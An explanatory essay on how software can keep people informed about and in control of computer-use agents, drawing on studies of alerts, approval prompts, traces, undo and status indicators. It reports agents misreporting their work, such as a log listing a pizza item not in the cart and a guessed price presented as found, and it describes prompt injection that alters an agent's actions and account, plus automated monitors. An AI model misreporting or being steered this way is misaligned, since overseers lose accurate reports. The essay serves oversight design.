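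Wickens, Dixon and colleagues tested this with a simulated drone in *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*. Pilots had to complete a mission and search the ground while monitoring the aircraft's systems for failures. One group had no alarm, another had a perfect one, and two had alarms that were right only 60% of the time. One of these imperfect alarms was set to give false alerts and the other to miss failures. The pilots' eye movements fitted the distinction between compliance and reliance. The invoice alerts would be right only 27% of the time, far less often than the drone's imperfect alarms.

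A designer can raise the threshold so that the checker flags an entry only on stronger evidence. Suppose it then catches 70% of wrong entries and flags 1% of correct ones. It raises 2.8 true alerts and about two false ones per job, so 59% of its alerts are real. Compared with the lower threshold, it misses 0.8 more errors per job but raises 8.6 fewer alerts. If checking an alert takes a minute, the lower threshold is worth keeping only when a missed error would take up more than about 11 minutes of the user's time, and only if the user checks all 13 alerts.

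Graded alerts remove the need to choose a single threshold. The agent could interrupt for the five or so entries above the higher threshold and list the other eight or nine at the end of the job. Fewer than one in ten of the listed entries would be wrong, which is too few to justify interruptions but enough to justify a quick look. Sidekick's colours are also a form of graded alert.

Making alerts easy to check also helps. In laboratory experiments, the cry-wolf effect was much weaker when people had information showing whether an alarm was valid. An alert that shows the invoice beside the completed form might take five seconds to check, so all 13 would take about a minute. Checking all 13 could take a quarter of an hour if the writer has to open both programs and find the entry each time.

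### What approval prompts show and when they appear

An approval prompt appears before every action of a certain kind, whether or not anything looks wrong. A prompt before each Save would precede a wrong entry only four times in 200, so it would be much less informative than even the 27% alert.

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares the contents of approval prompts. Some contain only the question "Allow this action?", with no details about the action. Most prompts in products show the raw command on a single line. Others explain the risk, and the most informative ones show an entire plan or the changes to a file.

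A raw command is even less helpful with a computer-use agent, since hardly anyone can judge "click at 412, 880". A prompt about an invoice should show the supplier, amount and field, taken from the form itself. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of eight people using agents, in which the most frequent error was a mismatch between the action the agent listed and the one it performed. One agent listed a click on 4 July when the screenshot showed 9 July selected.

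*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, suggests that prompts should also show whether the user could recover from the action. That may not be enough, because *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed to judge an action may lie outside that action. For example, changing a supplier's bank details is easy to reverse, and paying that supplier the next day looks routine, but together the two actions can send money to a thief. The payment prompt should therefore mention that the bank details have changed.

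Products differ in when they ask. OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025) describes a browser agent, since absorbed into ChatGPT, that was meant to ask before any significant action, such as placing an order or sending an email. It handed control to the user for passwords and payment details, and required close supervision on the most sensitive sites. According to Google's *The new era of browsing*, Chrome's auto browse pauses before tasks such as making a purchase or posting on social media. For desktop programs, OpenAI's Codex asks before it first uses each app and offers an "Always allow" button. It may also ask before sensitive or disruptive actions. But permission to use the accounting program covers all 200 invoices, and granting it doesn't confirm that invoice 40 is correct.

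### How often people approve without checking

The largest set of figures comes from coding agents, whose prompts mostly concern commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of the commands are probably safe, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents, which suggests they are willing to say no when they have something worth reading, although a rejected plan may only mean that the user wanted something else.

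To find out whether people were checking prompts, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated check, in which a model reviews each action, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers stopped six commands that the automated check had let through, so requiring approval from both would have raised the total only to 943.

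The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so people may be more careful with their own work. Anthropic was also testing a product it was about to make the default. In real use, among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. These figures are weaker evidence because users chose their own mode and may have used the two modes for different work.

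Still, the results greatly weaken the case for asking. In the earlier example, a one-minute question was worth asking if there was more than a 5% chance that saving the invoice would waste 20 minutes, assuming the user always answered correctly. If users catch only 13.6% of errors, that chance has to be above 37%. At the 5% catch rate of a long session, the question never saves more time on average than it takes.

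Many people avoid permission prompts. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. Nearly half of active command-line users had written rules that automatically allow some commands, and most of those rules were broad enough to let almost anything run.

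*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) links automatic approval to the design of prompts. Of 290 reports of file problems involving agents, 105 concerned users' review of agent actions. In 80 of these, the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative (some reports involved both). One prompt showed only a command to run a set-up script. The command looked routine, but the script could have done anything. The reports cover only cases where something went wrong, so they don't show how often automatic approval goes well. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns against reading repeated approval as growing trust, since users may approve out of habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving.

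### Fewer prompts, and who chooses them

If each prompt makes people less likely to read the next, designers should save prompts for actions where a mistake would be serious and hard to undo. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a way to do this, in which software sorts actions by how reversible they are and how much damage they could do. It blocks actions on a forbidden list, allows those on a safe list, and sends everything else to a person.

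In the invoice job, saving an entry could go on the safe list, because the user can edit it later. Paying the suppliers is not safe in this way, so the agent would ask once before the payment run and show the total and any unusual items. But if the company pays everything in the accounts at five o'clock, saving an entry at 4:59 would no longer belong on the safe list, because the user would have only a minute to correct it before the payment went out.

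A few checks during the job can catch mistakes before they spread. Zhou and colleagues built a model that schedules these checks by comparing the time a person needs to confirm the work with the expected time to find an error and redo everything after it. They tested it with 48 participants who supervised simulated agents in a shopping task, an image-editing task and a game. Compared with a single check at the end, these checks cut completion time by 13.54%, and 39 of the 48 participants preferred them.

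In the model, one error spoils every later step. That is nearly true when an agent has confused two fields, though not when it has misread a single amount. The writer should therefore check the first few invoices carefully. Together with approving the plan at the start and the payments at the end, this makes three planned interruptions instead of 200.

Fewer prompts also mean that someone other than the user decides what is important. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) found that the only alternative to constant prompts is often an AI reviewer over which users have little or no control. Anthropic's automated check is one such reviewer, although users can add rules for actions it must always block. Anthropic decides what else counts as risky, and it has a commercial interest in fewer interruptions. It advertises that business customers who use the check complete about 25% more code changes.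 Even a reviewer without that interest would not know that the user's company is in a legal dispute with a supplier, and that sending the supplier an ordinary payment reminder could cause real harm.

Users could write the rules themselves. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) studies people without a software background who set limits in plain language, based on the consequences of an action. Most people could write a rule such as "Ask me before anything reaches a supplier." But if a model has to judge whether an action reaches a supplier, the company that made the model still makes part of the decision. Ordinary software can enforce narrower rules, such as asking before every click on Send or every payment above 1,000, but these rules lead to some unnecessary questions.

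How an agent handles actions that nobody foresaw matters at least as much as who writes the rules. An agent with lists of safe and forbidden actions asks the user about anything on neither list, while an agent with an automated reviewer takes an unforeseen action unless the reviewer blocks it. Using a reviewer saves many prompts, but the user may never learn that there was a decision to make. A line at the end of the job, such as "Sent three emails to suppliers without asking", would at least let them change the rule before the next job.

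## Showing afterwards what was done

When the writer returns to the invoices after 100 minutes, the form is blank and the accounts contain about 200 new entries. Someone watching the agent needs to know what it is doing and what it will do next, but someone who returns later needs to know what changed, what the agent assumed, what it tried without success, and what they can still undo.

*A framework for asynchronous change awareness in collaborative documents and workspaces* (Tam and Greenberg, 2006) extended the work on workspace awareness to people who have been away. They first want to know whether anything has changed since they last looked, and then where, what, how, when and why it changed, and who changed it. Tam and Greenberg separate process history, the steps that led to a change, from outcome history, the difference between the old state and the new one. An artist studying a visual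 effect wants the process, while a newspaper editor reviewing a reporter's article wants only the outcome. Like the editor, the report writer mostly needs the outcome, but when an entry turns out to be wrong, they need the process to check whether the same mistake affects other entries.

People are poor at finding changes by comparing versions themselves. In the Canadian town of Canmore, planning officials and developers exchanged many versions of a plan for a housing estate. The officials approved one without noticing that the developers had added a gate at the main entrance, and didn't find out until it was built. The gate was a small mark on a complicated drawing in which much else had changed. Someone checking 200 new entries could just as easily miss one wrong amount.

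### What people missed in a step-by-step trace

A trace is a record of an agent's steps that its software shows to the user as text, screenshots or a replay. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of traces run at Microsoft Research, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. All three used Magentic-UI, a research agent that works in a web browser. Its basic trace lists the plan, describes every action, summarises groups of actions and links them to screenshots.

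In the first study, people gave the agent three jobs at once: put a Hawaiian pizza in a restaurant's online cart, collect every tuna appetiser from a recipe site, and calculate what a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. They could correct the agent or take over at any time. Among the attempts that reached an answer, 1 of 9 pizza orders, 5 of 10 recipe lists and 10 of 12 aquarium calculations were wrong.

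The one failed pizza order also included garlic puffs and fries. The log listed three items, and the participant read and believed it, but the cart held only two. In six aquarium calculations, the agent estimated the youth price because it could not find it. Only three people noticed, and none of them reached the correct answer. Only two people noticed that the agent had also assumed the family lived outside Washington state, which affects the price.

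The participants found the trace long and repetitive, and hard to get back into after they missed a part. Some saw a warning sign but did not act on it. One noticed that the agent was not on the aquarium's official website and decided to trust it anyway.

### Flowchart, citations and specification

For the second study, the researchers designed three shorter summaries. The flowchart shows the agent's main actions as linked boxes. The citation version is a short justification of the answer, with underlined phrases that open the relevant screenshots. The specification is a checklist of requirements the answer must meet, followed by the assumptions the agent made, for example that the family would bring no guests to the aquarium.

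Twelve people, eight of them from the first study, imagined returning to a finished task and judged whether the answer was correct.

| Summary | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds |
| Citations | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

Each summary came with different tasks, so the tasks may explain some of the difference. Participants' explanations are more informative. Those who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable. One wrote that the steps "seem logical, so I would believe it is correct". A flowchart for the aquarium would look equally logical whether the agent had found the youth price or made it up. The specification could show that the price was an assumption, and participants praised it for showing assumptions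 and what the agent had failed to find.

### Faster, more confident and hardly more accurate

The third study tested an interface that combined the specification with the full trace. Each requirement had a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross. Selecting a requirement or an assumption took the user to the relevant text and to a screenshot with the evidence highlighted. Twelve new participants judged eight answers each, four with this interface and four with the ordinary trace. Half the answers were wrong.

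The researchers report the differences as Hedges' g, which is the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual results, with a correction for small samples. They treat 0.2 as a small effect, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large.

| Measure | Ordinary trace | New interface | Hedges' g (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time taken when people recognised a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | -0.65 (-1.54 to 0.12) |
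| Correct judgements, all answers | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 (-0.52 to 0.94) |
| Confidence when people accepted a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |

The intervals show that 12 people are too few to establish much. The interval for time includes zero, so the data are compatible with no saving. The interval for accuracy runs from a moderate loss to a large gain. Only the interval for the rise in confidence excludes zero, and it does so narrowly.

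The percentages correspond to 35 and 37 correct judgements out of 48. The published averages imply that people recognised 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either interface, and that the two extra correct judgements came from right answers that people no longer rejected. The speed result is therefore based on 13 judgements per interface, and the confidence result on 11.

The participants knew they were there to check, and many used the open web to redo the task, which may have reduced the differences in accuracy. The researchers wrote the checklists by hand, based on the agent's account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as met got a green tick. They suspect the ticks contributed to the misplaced confidence. The study is too small to measure that harm, but designers can't assume that a better-organised trace will help people catch more errors.

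### Replays, marks and graphs

A replay lets people see the work they missed, so it seems a natural way to catch up. *Recovery from Interruptions to a Dynamic Monitoring Task* (St. John, Smallman and Manes, 2005) tested replays with 35 people, whose task was to watch about 50 aircraft in a naval simulation and report significant changes, such as a sudden descent. Five times in each 15-minute session, the screen went blank for 30 seconds or two minutes while the aircraft kept moving. One group had no help in catching up. The other four groups each had a different aid: a replay at 20 times normal speed, the same replay with red triangles on the aircraft that had changed, the triangles without a replay, or a table of changes in which selecting a row highlighted the aircraft on the map.

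People with the table responded 57% faster than those with no help and missed nothing. People with only the triangles missed few changes but made the most mistakes about what had changed. People with the plain replay reported only half of the changes that happened during interruptions. They still used the replay about 30 times a session, although in one analysis the time spent watching it made them slower than people with no help.

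At 20 times normal speed, the invoice job would last five minutes and each invoice would be on the screen for 1.5 seconds. Narration like that in Sidekick's replay would have to leave out nearly everything at that speed. Replay is more useful for a single invoice that the writer already knows is wrong. The table had an advantage that an agent's software may lack, because the simulation had an exact record of every change and the experimenters had decided in advance which changes mattered.

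Marks on changed objects help people find a few changes among many old items. *Vibe-GUIDE* (Chou, Choudhuri and colleagues, 2026) describes a programming tool that draws a project as a map. Parts of the map blink while the agent works on them, and the changed parts stay highlighted until the developer's next request. A list beside the map records what the agent added, modified or removed, which is useful because a deleted item leaves nothing to highlight. Eight developers who used the tool understood their project about as well as eight who had only a chat. The tool's users rated the work as more mentally demanding but less effortful, and trusted the agent less. The tool differed from the chat in many ways, so these results don't show what effect the marks had. For the invoices, highlighting every new entry would not help the writer much.

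A graph did better in another study than the flowchart did at Microsoft. *From Review to Reuse* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes Trace2Flow, which turns a finished job into a graph whose boxes open to show the inputs and outputs of each step. Twenty people judged whether an agent had completed office tasks correctly. They were right in 15 of 23 sessions with the graph and in seven of 23 with only the chat.

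The kind of error seems to explain much of this success, since the graph helped most when material went to the wrong place or a step was missing. In one task the agent filled only two of the three sheets it should have filled, and a participant using the graph noticed that "there should be a third branch". The graph helped less when the agent had accepted a fictional place in a CV as European. Three of six people caught that error with the graph, and two of six caught it without. Every job in the study contained an error, so the results don't show whether the graph also leads people to reject correct work.

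Suppose the agent enters invoice 40 as 4,800.00 instead of 480.00. The forms of record would show the mistake in these ways:

| Form of record | Best use | What it shows of invoice 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Step list | Reconstructing the order of events | One ordinary-looking line in 1,000 |
| Screenshots | Checking what a program displayed | The wrong figure, if the user opens the right picture |
| Narrated replay | Seeing how a known error arose | The wrong figure for 1.5 seconds |
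| Marks on changed objects | Finding a few changes among many old items | The same highlight as on every other new entry |
| Before-and-after comparison | Listing every lasting change | A new entry of 4,800.00 |

None of them shows that the figure is wrong unless the user also has the invoice.

### Verified state in place of steps

Yang, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Task-State Governance*, put the intended result next to the actual one. Their prototype, TaskVM, makes the state of the user's programs the main thing to inspect, in place of the agent's steps. It has three columns: the values the user wants ("desired"), the facts that must not change ("preserve"), and what the programs currently display ("observed"). If a user postpones a project briefing by a day, the calendar entry and the team announcement must change, but a flight booking must stay as it is. The task is complete only if

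observed state satisfies desired state, and observed state satisfies preserved facts.

The agent's report that it has finished does not establish whether either condition is met. A separate verifier takes new screenshots and checks them without access to the agent's conversation. In the pizza order, it would have looked for three items in the cart and found two. However, the agent and the verifier run on the same model, so both could misread the same digit.

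In an automated test, TaskVM met every condition in 21 of 36 tasks, compared with 18 for the same model working directly, but took about 2.2 times as long. At that rate, the invoice job would take three hours and 40 minutes. Checking the accounts only once, at the end, would take less time but find errors later.

Yang and colleagues also had 37 people supervise recorded jobs, using TaskVM for some and a chat beside a view of the screen for others. On seven-point scales, people rated their control over recovering from errors at 5.56 with TaskVM and 4.63 with the chat, and their trust at 5.54 and 4.36. Eleven people used TaskVM's rollback, while two asked for a rollback in the chat. But people's interventions succeeded equally often with each interface, in 12 of 35 cases at the first check and 18 of 35 by the end.

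People seemed to judge their own knowledge better with TaskVM than with the chat. Asked about the state of the task, they were about 70% confident with either interface, but got every question right 57% of the time with TaskVM and 45% with the chat. The gap between confidence and accuracy was about half as large with TaskVM, at 13.2 points compared with 25.8, though these figures come from about 20 sets of answers for each interface. Participants followed the jobs as they ran, so the benefit for someone returning to a finished job remains untested.

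### What the user can still undo

The record should show which actions can be reversed, so that a user who finds a mistake knows whether they can undo it. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes the agent's own context, which software can always cut back to an earlier point, from changes to the outside world, which software can only partly reverse. For example, deleting invoice 40 from the agent's conversation leaves it in the accounts.

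TaskVM sorts actions into three groups. The user can fully reverse some actions, such as filling in a draft. The user can only compensate for others, for example by sending a cancellation after a mistaken notice. The third group, which includes completed payments, is irreversible. Before a rollback, TaskVM previews the steps it would restore, marks the effects it cannot automatically compensate for, and locks irreversible items.

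*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three requirements for exact restoration: the software has saved the earlier state in full, the person has the authority to write it back, and nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the change. If the company pays its suppliers at five o'clock, invoice 40 meets the last requirement until then. Afterwards the supplier has 4,320.00 too much. Asking for a refund is compensation rather than restoration, and it may take weeks and may fail.

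Restoring an old copy can also erase what someone else has added since, as Waghmare and Sufi found in tests with text files. A method that merged the versions kept additions that were in a separate paragraph and left overlapping edits for a person to decide. If the writer restored the morning's backup of the accounts, they would also lose any payment a colleague had recorded since. An undo button should therefore work on individual entries and warn the writer if anyone has edited them since.

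### A return screen for the invoices

Suppose the agent worked from 10:00 to 11:40, saved 197 invoices and made the mistake on invoice 40. The writer could return to a screen like this:

| Item | What the writer reads |
|---|---|
| Result | "197 of 200 invoices saved. The accounts are 4,320.00 higher than the invoices." |
| Differences | "Invoice 40: 480.00 on the invoice, 4,800.00 in the accounts", with a picture of each |
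| Tried and failed | "Invoices 87, 112 and 160 not saved: no tax number. Searched the suppliers' earlier invoices and found none." |
| Assumptions | "Twelve invoices named no currency. Entered in euros." |
| Other changes | "197 messages archived. Three emails sent to suppliers." |
| Unchanged, as required | "Suppliers' bank details: same as at 10:00." |
| Undo | "Entries: edit or delete until payment at 17:00. Emails: send a correction." |
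| Details | The steps and screenshots for any invoice, on request |

Users in the *ReUseIt* (2025) study of web agents asked for a short summary at the top, with the reasoning available on demand. They also wanted confirmation that the agent had done what it said. *ReUseIt* suggests warning users when the agent's summary does not match the screen.

To find the wrong amount, the software has to compare figures from the original invoices with figures from the saved entries, without using the agent's notes. Suppose the 197 invoices add up to 91,560.00 and the entries to 95,880.00. The difference of 4,320.00 shows that something is wrong, and comparing each invoice with its entry shows where. The writer looks at the two pictures and changes 4,800.00 to 480.00, after which the totals match. The steps for invoice 40 may then show whether the cause, such as an unusual layout, affects other invoices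 from the same supplier.

The software needs both comparisons, because two errors can cancel out in the total, and an invoice that the agent entered twice can match its original both times. If the checking software misreads an invoice the same way the agent did, neither comparison will catch the error. Listing entries that are far above a supplier's usual amount, each with a picture of the invoice, would give the writer another chance to notice it.

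### When a tidy account makes a wrong result look right

A screen like this could make people trust wrong answers more. People accepted wrong answers because the process looked reasonable, and became more confident when the evidence was better organised. One participant in Wu and colleagues' study counted three CVs and three rows in the results, and assumed that the agent had succeeded. They compared this to reading a bank statement, where "you assume the summary is correct without checking each entry". *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found a similar problem with models' written reasoning. Readers' trust depended mainly on whether they agreed with the answer, and they could overlook a missing step because it seemed too obvious to mention.

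This is a good argument against summaries that only restate the agent's account, but it doesn't favor untidy ones, since people in the third Microsoft study missed just as many wrong answers with the ordinary trace. Comparing separate sources seems to help. In Wu and colleagues' study, people who looked only at the output judged correctly in one of ten sessions, and those who looked only at the graph in neither of two. People who compared sources, such as the request and the output, were right in 17 of 23. Participants chose how to check, so part of the difference may be that careful people make more comparisons.

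The return screen makes the most important comparison for the writer and shows both figures. It could label each saved invoice "matches the invoice", "differs" or "not checked" instead of giving every one a green tick. If the software could read only 150 of the 197 invoices, the top line should show that 47 entries are unchecked.

The writer could also compare a few entries with their invoices by hand. If a fifth of the entries are wrong, a random sample of ten will include at least one wrong entry about nine times in ten. If only the entry for invoice 40 is wrong, the sample has a 5% chance of including it.

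## Making indicators noticeable and trustworthy

An indicator can fail because the user never sees it, or because it is wrong when they do. A user concentrating on a paragraph may miss a border that lights up around the display, or they may see the border go dark while the agent is still typing. A thicker border is easier to notice, but it will also mislead more people when it is wrong.

Much of the evidence on the first failure comes from older indicators with a similar purpose, such as webcam lights and browser padlocks.

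### The light beside the camera

Portnoff, Lee and colleagues (2015), in *Somebody's Watching Me?*, seated 98 people at laptops with a blue light next to the webcam. They told participants only that the study was about how people perform tasks on a computer. Each person spent 10 to 15 minutes reading, writing an essay, playing a game or watching a talk, and then took a short paper test in front of the laptop. The webcam recorded for ten seconds and the light came on at one random moment during the computer task and another during the test.

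Of the 98 participants, 27 mentioned the light or the webcam when asked afterwards whether anything unexpected had happened during the computer task. Nobody mentioned either for the paper test. When given a list of possible events, 44 people (45%) picked the light for the computer task and five (5%) picked it for the paper test. The recordings support these higher figures, because 46 of the 94 people who let their recordings be used had looked at the lens during the computer task.

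All 46 people who looked at the light did so within four seconds, 33 of them immediately. The light seems to have caught their attention by turning on, and people who missed that moment didn't notice it later. An agent's border may stay lit for 100 minutes, which gives people more chances to notice it, but after the first few seconds they have to look for it.

People also didn't always know what the light meant. Of the 44 who picked the light, 20 didn't also pick "the webcam began recording", although some may not have realised they could choose both.

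In a second experiment, 81 people watched the talk and took the paper test. For 44 of them, software showed a translucent red camera icon in addition to the usual light. The icon filled the screen, blinked three times, shrank into the top right corner and kept blinking there for seven seconds.

| | Light only | Light and red camera |
|---|---|---|
| Noticed the sign during the video | 41% | 93% |
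| Noticed the sign during the paper test | 5% | 59% |
| Reported a recording during the video | 38% | 25% |

The last difference may be due to chance, but the red camera clearly didn't improve understanding. Some people remembered only red arrows or shapes. An agent's sign therefore needs words as well as size and movement. Portnoff and colleagues changed the size, colour and movement together, so the experiment doesn't show which mattered most. In a pilot test, making the small light blink slowly brought no significant improvement.

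### Dots in the status bar

Android phones show a small indicator at the top of the screen when an app uses the camera or microphone. Guerra, Scalabrino and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Privacy Indicators*, tested it with 122 Android users, two of whom they later excluded. After a tutorial that covered the indicator, participants used simulated versions of familiar apps. In some tasks the app had an obvious reason to use the camera or microphone, such as taking a photo. In others the app used them without an obvious reason, such as turning on the camera while the person was writing a post.

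When an app's use of the camera or microphone was hidden and the indicator was showing, only six of 120 people (5%) noticed. The other 114 then saw screenshots of the task, including the screen with the indicator, and just ten corrected their answers. The participants had recently learned what the indicator meant and had to say after every task whether the app had used the camera or microphone, so they had more reason to look than the report writer would.

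When the use was obvious, 83% of participants identified it with the indicator and 78% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. They mostly worked it out from what the app was doing, such as showing a camera preview. An agent in a covered window offers no such clues, so its user has to depend on the indicator, and indicators did worst when those clues were missing.

Guerra and colleagues also tried a pop-up that showed a red icon and the app's name for five seconds, with red bands pulsing at the sides of the screen. In this smaller experiment, 16 of 19 people noticed hidden use of the camera with the pop-up, and none of 19 did with the standard indicator. For the microphone, 11 people noticed with the pop-up and four with the standard indicator.

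Whether people notice an indicator also depends on what they are doing. In *Visual Attention and Privacy Indicators in Android*, Guerra, Milanese and colleagues tracked the eyes of 29 students. The standard indicator appeared for eight seconds, and students looked at it for about one second during a quiz but not at all during a fast game. They looked at a pulsing disk for about two seconds in the quiz and a fifth of a second in the game. These figures are rough because the phone's own camera measured where people looked. Writing probably leaves less attention for an indicator than the quiz did but more than the game did. The software could repeat an important sign when the person stops typing.

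People may also interpret a dot by what is next to it. Johnson, Mutlu and colleagues (2026), in *I'm trying not to get hacked*, watched seven adults with intellectual and developmental disabilities use a weather app while the phone recorded its screen and sound. Five thought the screen-recording sign was part of the clock it overlapped. Four used the Wi-Fi or battery icon beside the microphone dot to interpret it, and one of these guessed that the dot was about charging, because orange means a low battery on their own devices. A sample of seven is too small to show how common such readings are, but an unlabelled agent icon in a crowded menu bar could be misread in the same way.

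### Seeing the same sign every day

Even if people notice a sign in a laboratory, they may respond to it less as they see it repeatedly, an effect called habituation. On one account, the brain forms a model of the sign at the first encounter and compares it with what the person sees later. If they match, the person pays less attention and relies on the memory. Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues, in *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, found that activity in the brain's visual centres dropped sharply at only the second exposure to a security warning.

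Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, followed the effect for longer, scanning people's brains and tracking their eyes over a five-day working week. Attention to the warnings partly recovered overnight but fell over the week as a whole. In a separate three-week experiment, people installing apps on their own phones paid less and less heed to warnings about the permissions the apps requested.

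Changing a warning's appearance, for example with a symbol, a red background, a jiggle or a zoom, slowed the decline in both experiments. *Paying Attention to Notifications* (BYU Marriott School of Business, 2018) reports a 20% benefit in people paying attention to the warnings and following them.

Varying an indicator's appearance suits rare warnings, such as one about the wrong year's accounts, better than mode signs. A mode sign should look the same every time. If the sign for "agent is using the keyboard" were a border on Monday and a jiggling icon on Tuesday, the user would have to work out its meaning each time. The designer can also show fewer warnings. At ten takeover warnings per job and one job each working day, the user would see 50 a week.

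### Why people don't miss a missing sign

A sign that disappears is harder to notice than one that appears. In *The Emperor's New Security Indicators*, Schechter, Dhamija and colleagues (2007) asked 67 customers of one bank to look up information in online accounts. Some used their own accounts, and others role-played a customer with a test account. The researchers made the connection look less safe at each successive login and recorded whether people still entered the password.

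| What the researchers changed | Entered the password | Of those using their own account |
|---|---|---|
| Removed the padlock and the "https" in the address | 63 of 63 | 27 of 27 |
| Replaced the customer's chosen security picture with a maintenance notice | 58 of 60 | 23 of 25 |
| Replaced the login page with a full-page warning | 30 of 57 | 8 of 22 |

The bank had repeatedly told its customers not to log in if their picture was missing. Participants always saw the changes in the same order, so we can't tell from the table exactly how much stronger the warning page was. Still, nobody stopped when the padlock was missing, while almost half stopped at the warning page. One participant continued past the warning because the correct picture then appeared, so a reassuring sign can cancel out a warning.

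A much larger experiment in Google's Chrome browser had a similar result. Some websites had certificates that made Chrome show the legal owner's name beside the address. *The Web's Identity Crisis* (Thompson, Shelton and colleagues, 2019) compared users who saw this name with users who had it hidden, over two weeks in January 2019 and with millions of browsers in each group. The experiment measured, among other things, how long people stayed, whether they submitted forms or card details, and what they downloaded. Hiding the name did not change most of these measures. People who saw the name did click more often to open details about the site.

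The sites were genuine, so users had no other reason to be suspicious. Chromium's *EV UI Moving to Page Info*, which explains why Chrome moved the name out of the address bar, acknowledges that no single study proves such a sign completely ineffective. Thompson and colleagues illustrate the general problem in their slides with two dashboard lights, "check engine" and "engine OK". A driver will probably notice "check engine" come on but may drive for weeks without noticing that "engine OK" has gone out.

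People may miss the absence of a sign partly because of change blindness, since nothing moves where the sign used to be. They would also have to remember that a sign belonged there. An unchecked invoice and a crashed agent therefore both need a visible sign, such as "not checked" or "Lost contact with the agent".

### What can make a sign false

People rarely question a missing indicator, so they cannot be relied on to catch one that fails. Protection against such failures depends largely on which part of the system produces the indicator.

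| Source of the sign | What can make it false | What can make it absent |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own account | The model misreads the screen, or text on a page misleads it | The model leaves out a step |
| The agent application | The application shows what it requested, not what happened | A crash, or notifications that the user has silenced |
| The browser | The browser marks one tab while the agent also uses others | Clicks that come from outside the browser |
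| The operating system | The system names a helper program instead of the agent | Actions that the system does not monitor |
| Hardware | Software controls the light separately from the device | The device has no light for that function |

The model's account is the least reliable of these. In the pizza order, for example, the log listed an item that wasn't in the cart. The account can also be wrong because of prompt injection, an attack in which someone places text on a web page or in a document to make an agent do something its user didn't ask for. Parker describes how Chrome has a second model check each action its agent proposes. The second model receives only data about the action, not the page's unfiltered content, so text on the page can't directly mislead it. A status display needs the same protection, because text that changes what an agent does could also change how the agent describes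 its actions.

The agent application can report which actions the model requested without relying on the model to describe them, but it may not be able to tell which of those actions reached their target. The agent names it shows can also be wrong. Cua lets each agent session supply a label that appears on its cursor, and warns that this label is not a credential. If one agent's program uses another's label, the cursor will show the wrong name.

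A browser with a built-in agent can more reliably show when the agent is acting, because the browser both carries out the clicks and draws the indicator. It is harder for the browser to recognize a desktop agent that operates it through the accessibility interface, because a screen reader may send the same kind of request.

A camera light is most trustworthy when the same circuit powers both the camera and the light. But as Portnoff and colleagues point out, software controls some webcam lights, and other researchers have recorded video on older Mac laptops without turning on the light. An accurate light can also be incomplete. Consumer Reports found that the light on many webcams comes on for the camera but not when only the microphone is active. An agent's click has no circuit of its own that could power a light, so even a lamp on the desk would depend on software to switch it on.

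### Letting the input switch on the sign

Software can imitate the wired light if the component that delivers the agent's input also switches on the indicator. Suppose the model writes "I'll check invoice 40 before entering it" and returns a batch of actions that types the amount and presses Save. An indicator based on the narration would show "Checking" while the form fills up. If the indicator were based on the input, it would show "Typing in Accounts", because the software must identify the window it is sending the text to.

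Cua's software illustrates where such a sign could go. Each input specifies either a particular window or the whole desktop as its target. Programs can connect to the software in several ways, but all their requests pass the same authorization check, and the software handles native input one action at a time. A sign attached at that point would cover every agent that uses the software, including one whose own application displays nothing.

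The delivery component should show the sign before sending input, and send nothing if it can't show the sign. Otherwise, a display fault leaves the agent working invisibly. The sign can stay on for ten seconds after each input so that it doesn't flicker during the six-second gaps between the invoice agent's actions.

A sign triggered by input doesn't cover everything the agent does. Taking a screenshot sends no input, so the component that captures the screen has to switch on the sign that shows the agent is reading. A connector that archives messages in the mail account also needs its own trigger. The model's narration is still useful for explaining why the agent takes an action, as long as the display labels it as the agent's description and keeps it separate from the activity sign.

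### A delivered click and a changed form

Even a sign that responds to delivered input can't show what the input did. Besides "confirmed" and "unverifiable", Cua has three more labels for an action's effect. A designer could translate all five for the user like this:

| Cua's label | What it means | What the user could read |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | Cua read the change back through the accessibility interface | "Amount now reads 480.00" |
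| Unverifiable | Cua can't tell whether the change took effect | "Sent 480.00 to Amount, not checked" |
| Suspected no effect | Cua suspects that nothing changed | "Amount may be unchanged" |
| Partial | Only part of the action took effect | "Entry incomplete" |
| Refused | Cua declined to carry out the action | "Not sent", with the reason |

Cua can confirm an action itself only when it works in the background on a control from the accessibility tree, not when it clicks a point in a screenshot. If the accounting program exposes no usable controls, Cua may report all 1,000 actions as unverifiable, and the writer would soon ignore the yellow marks.

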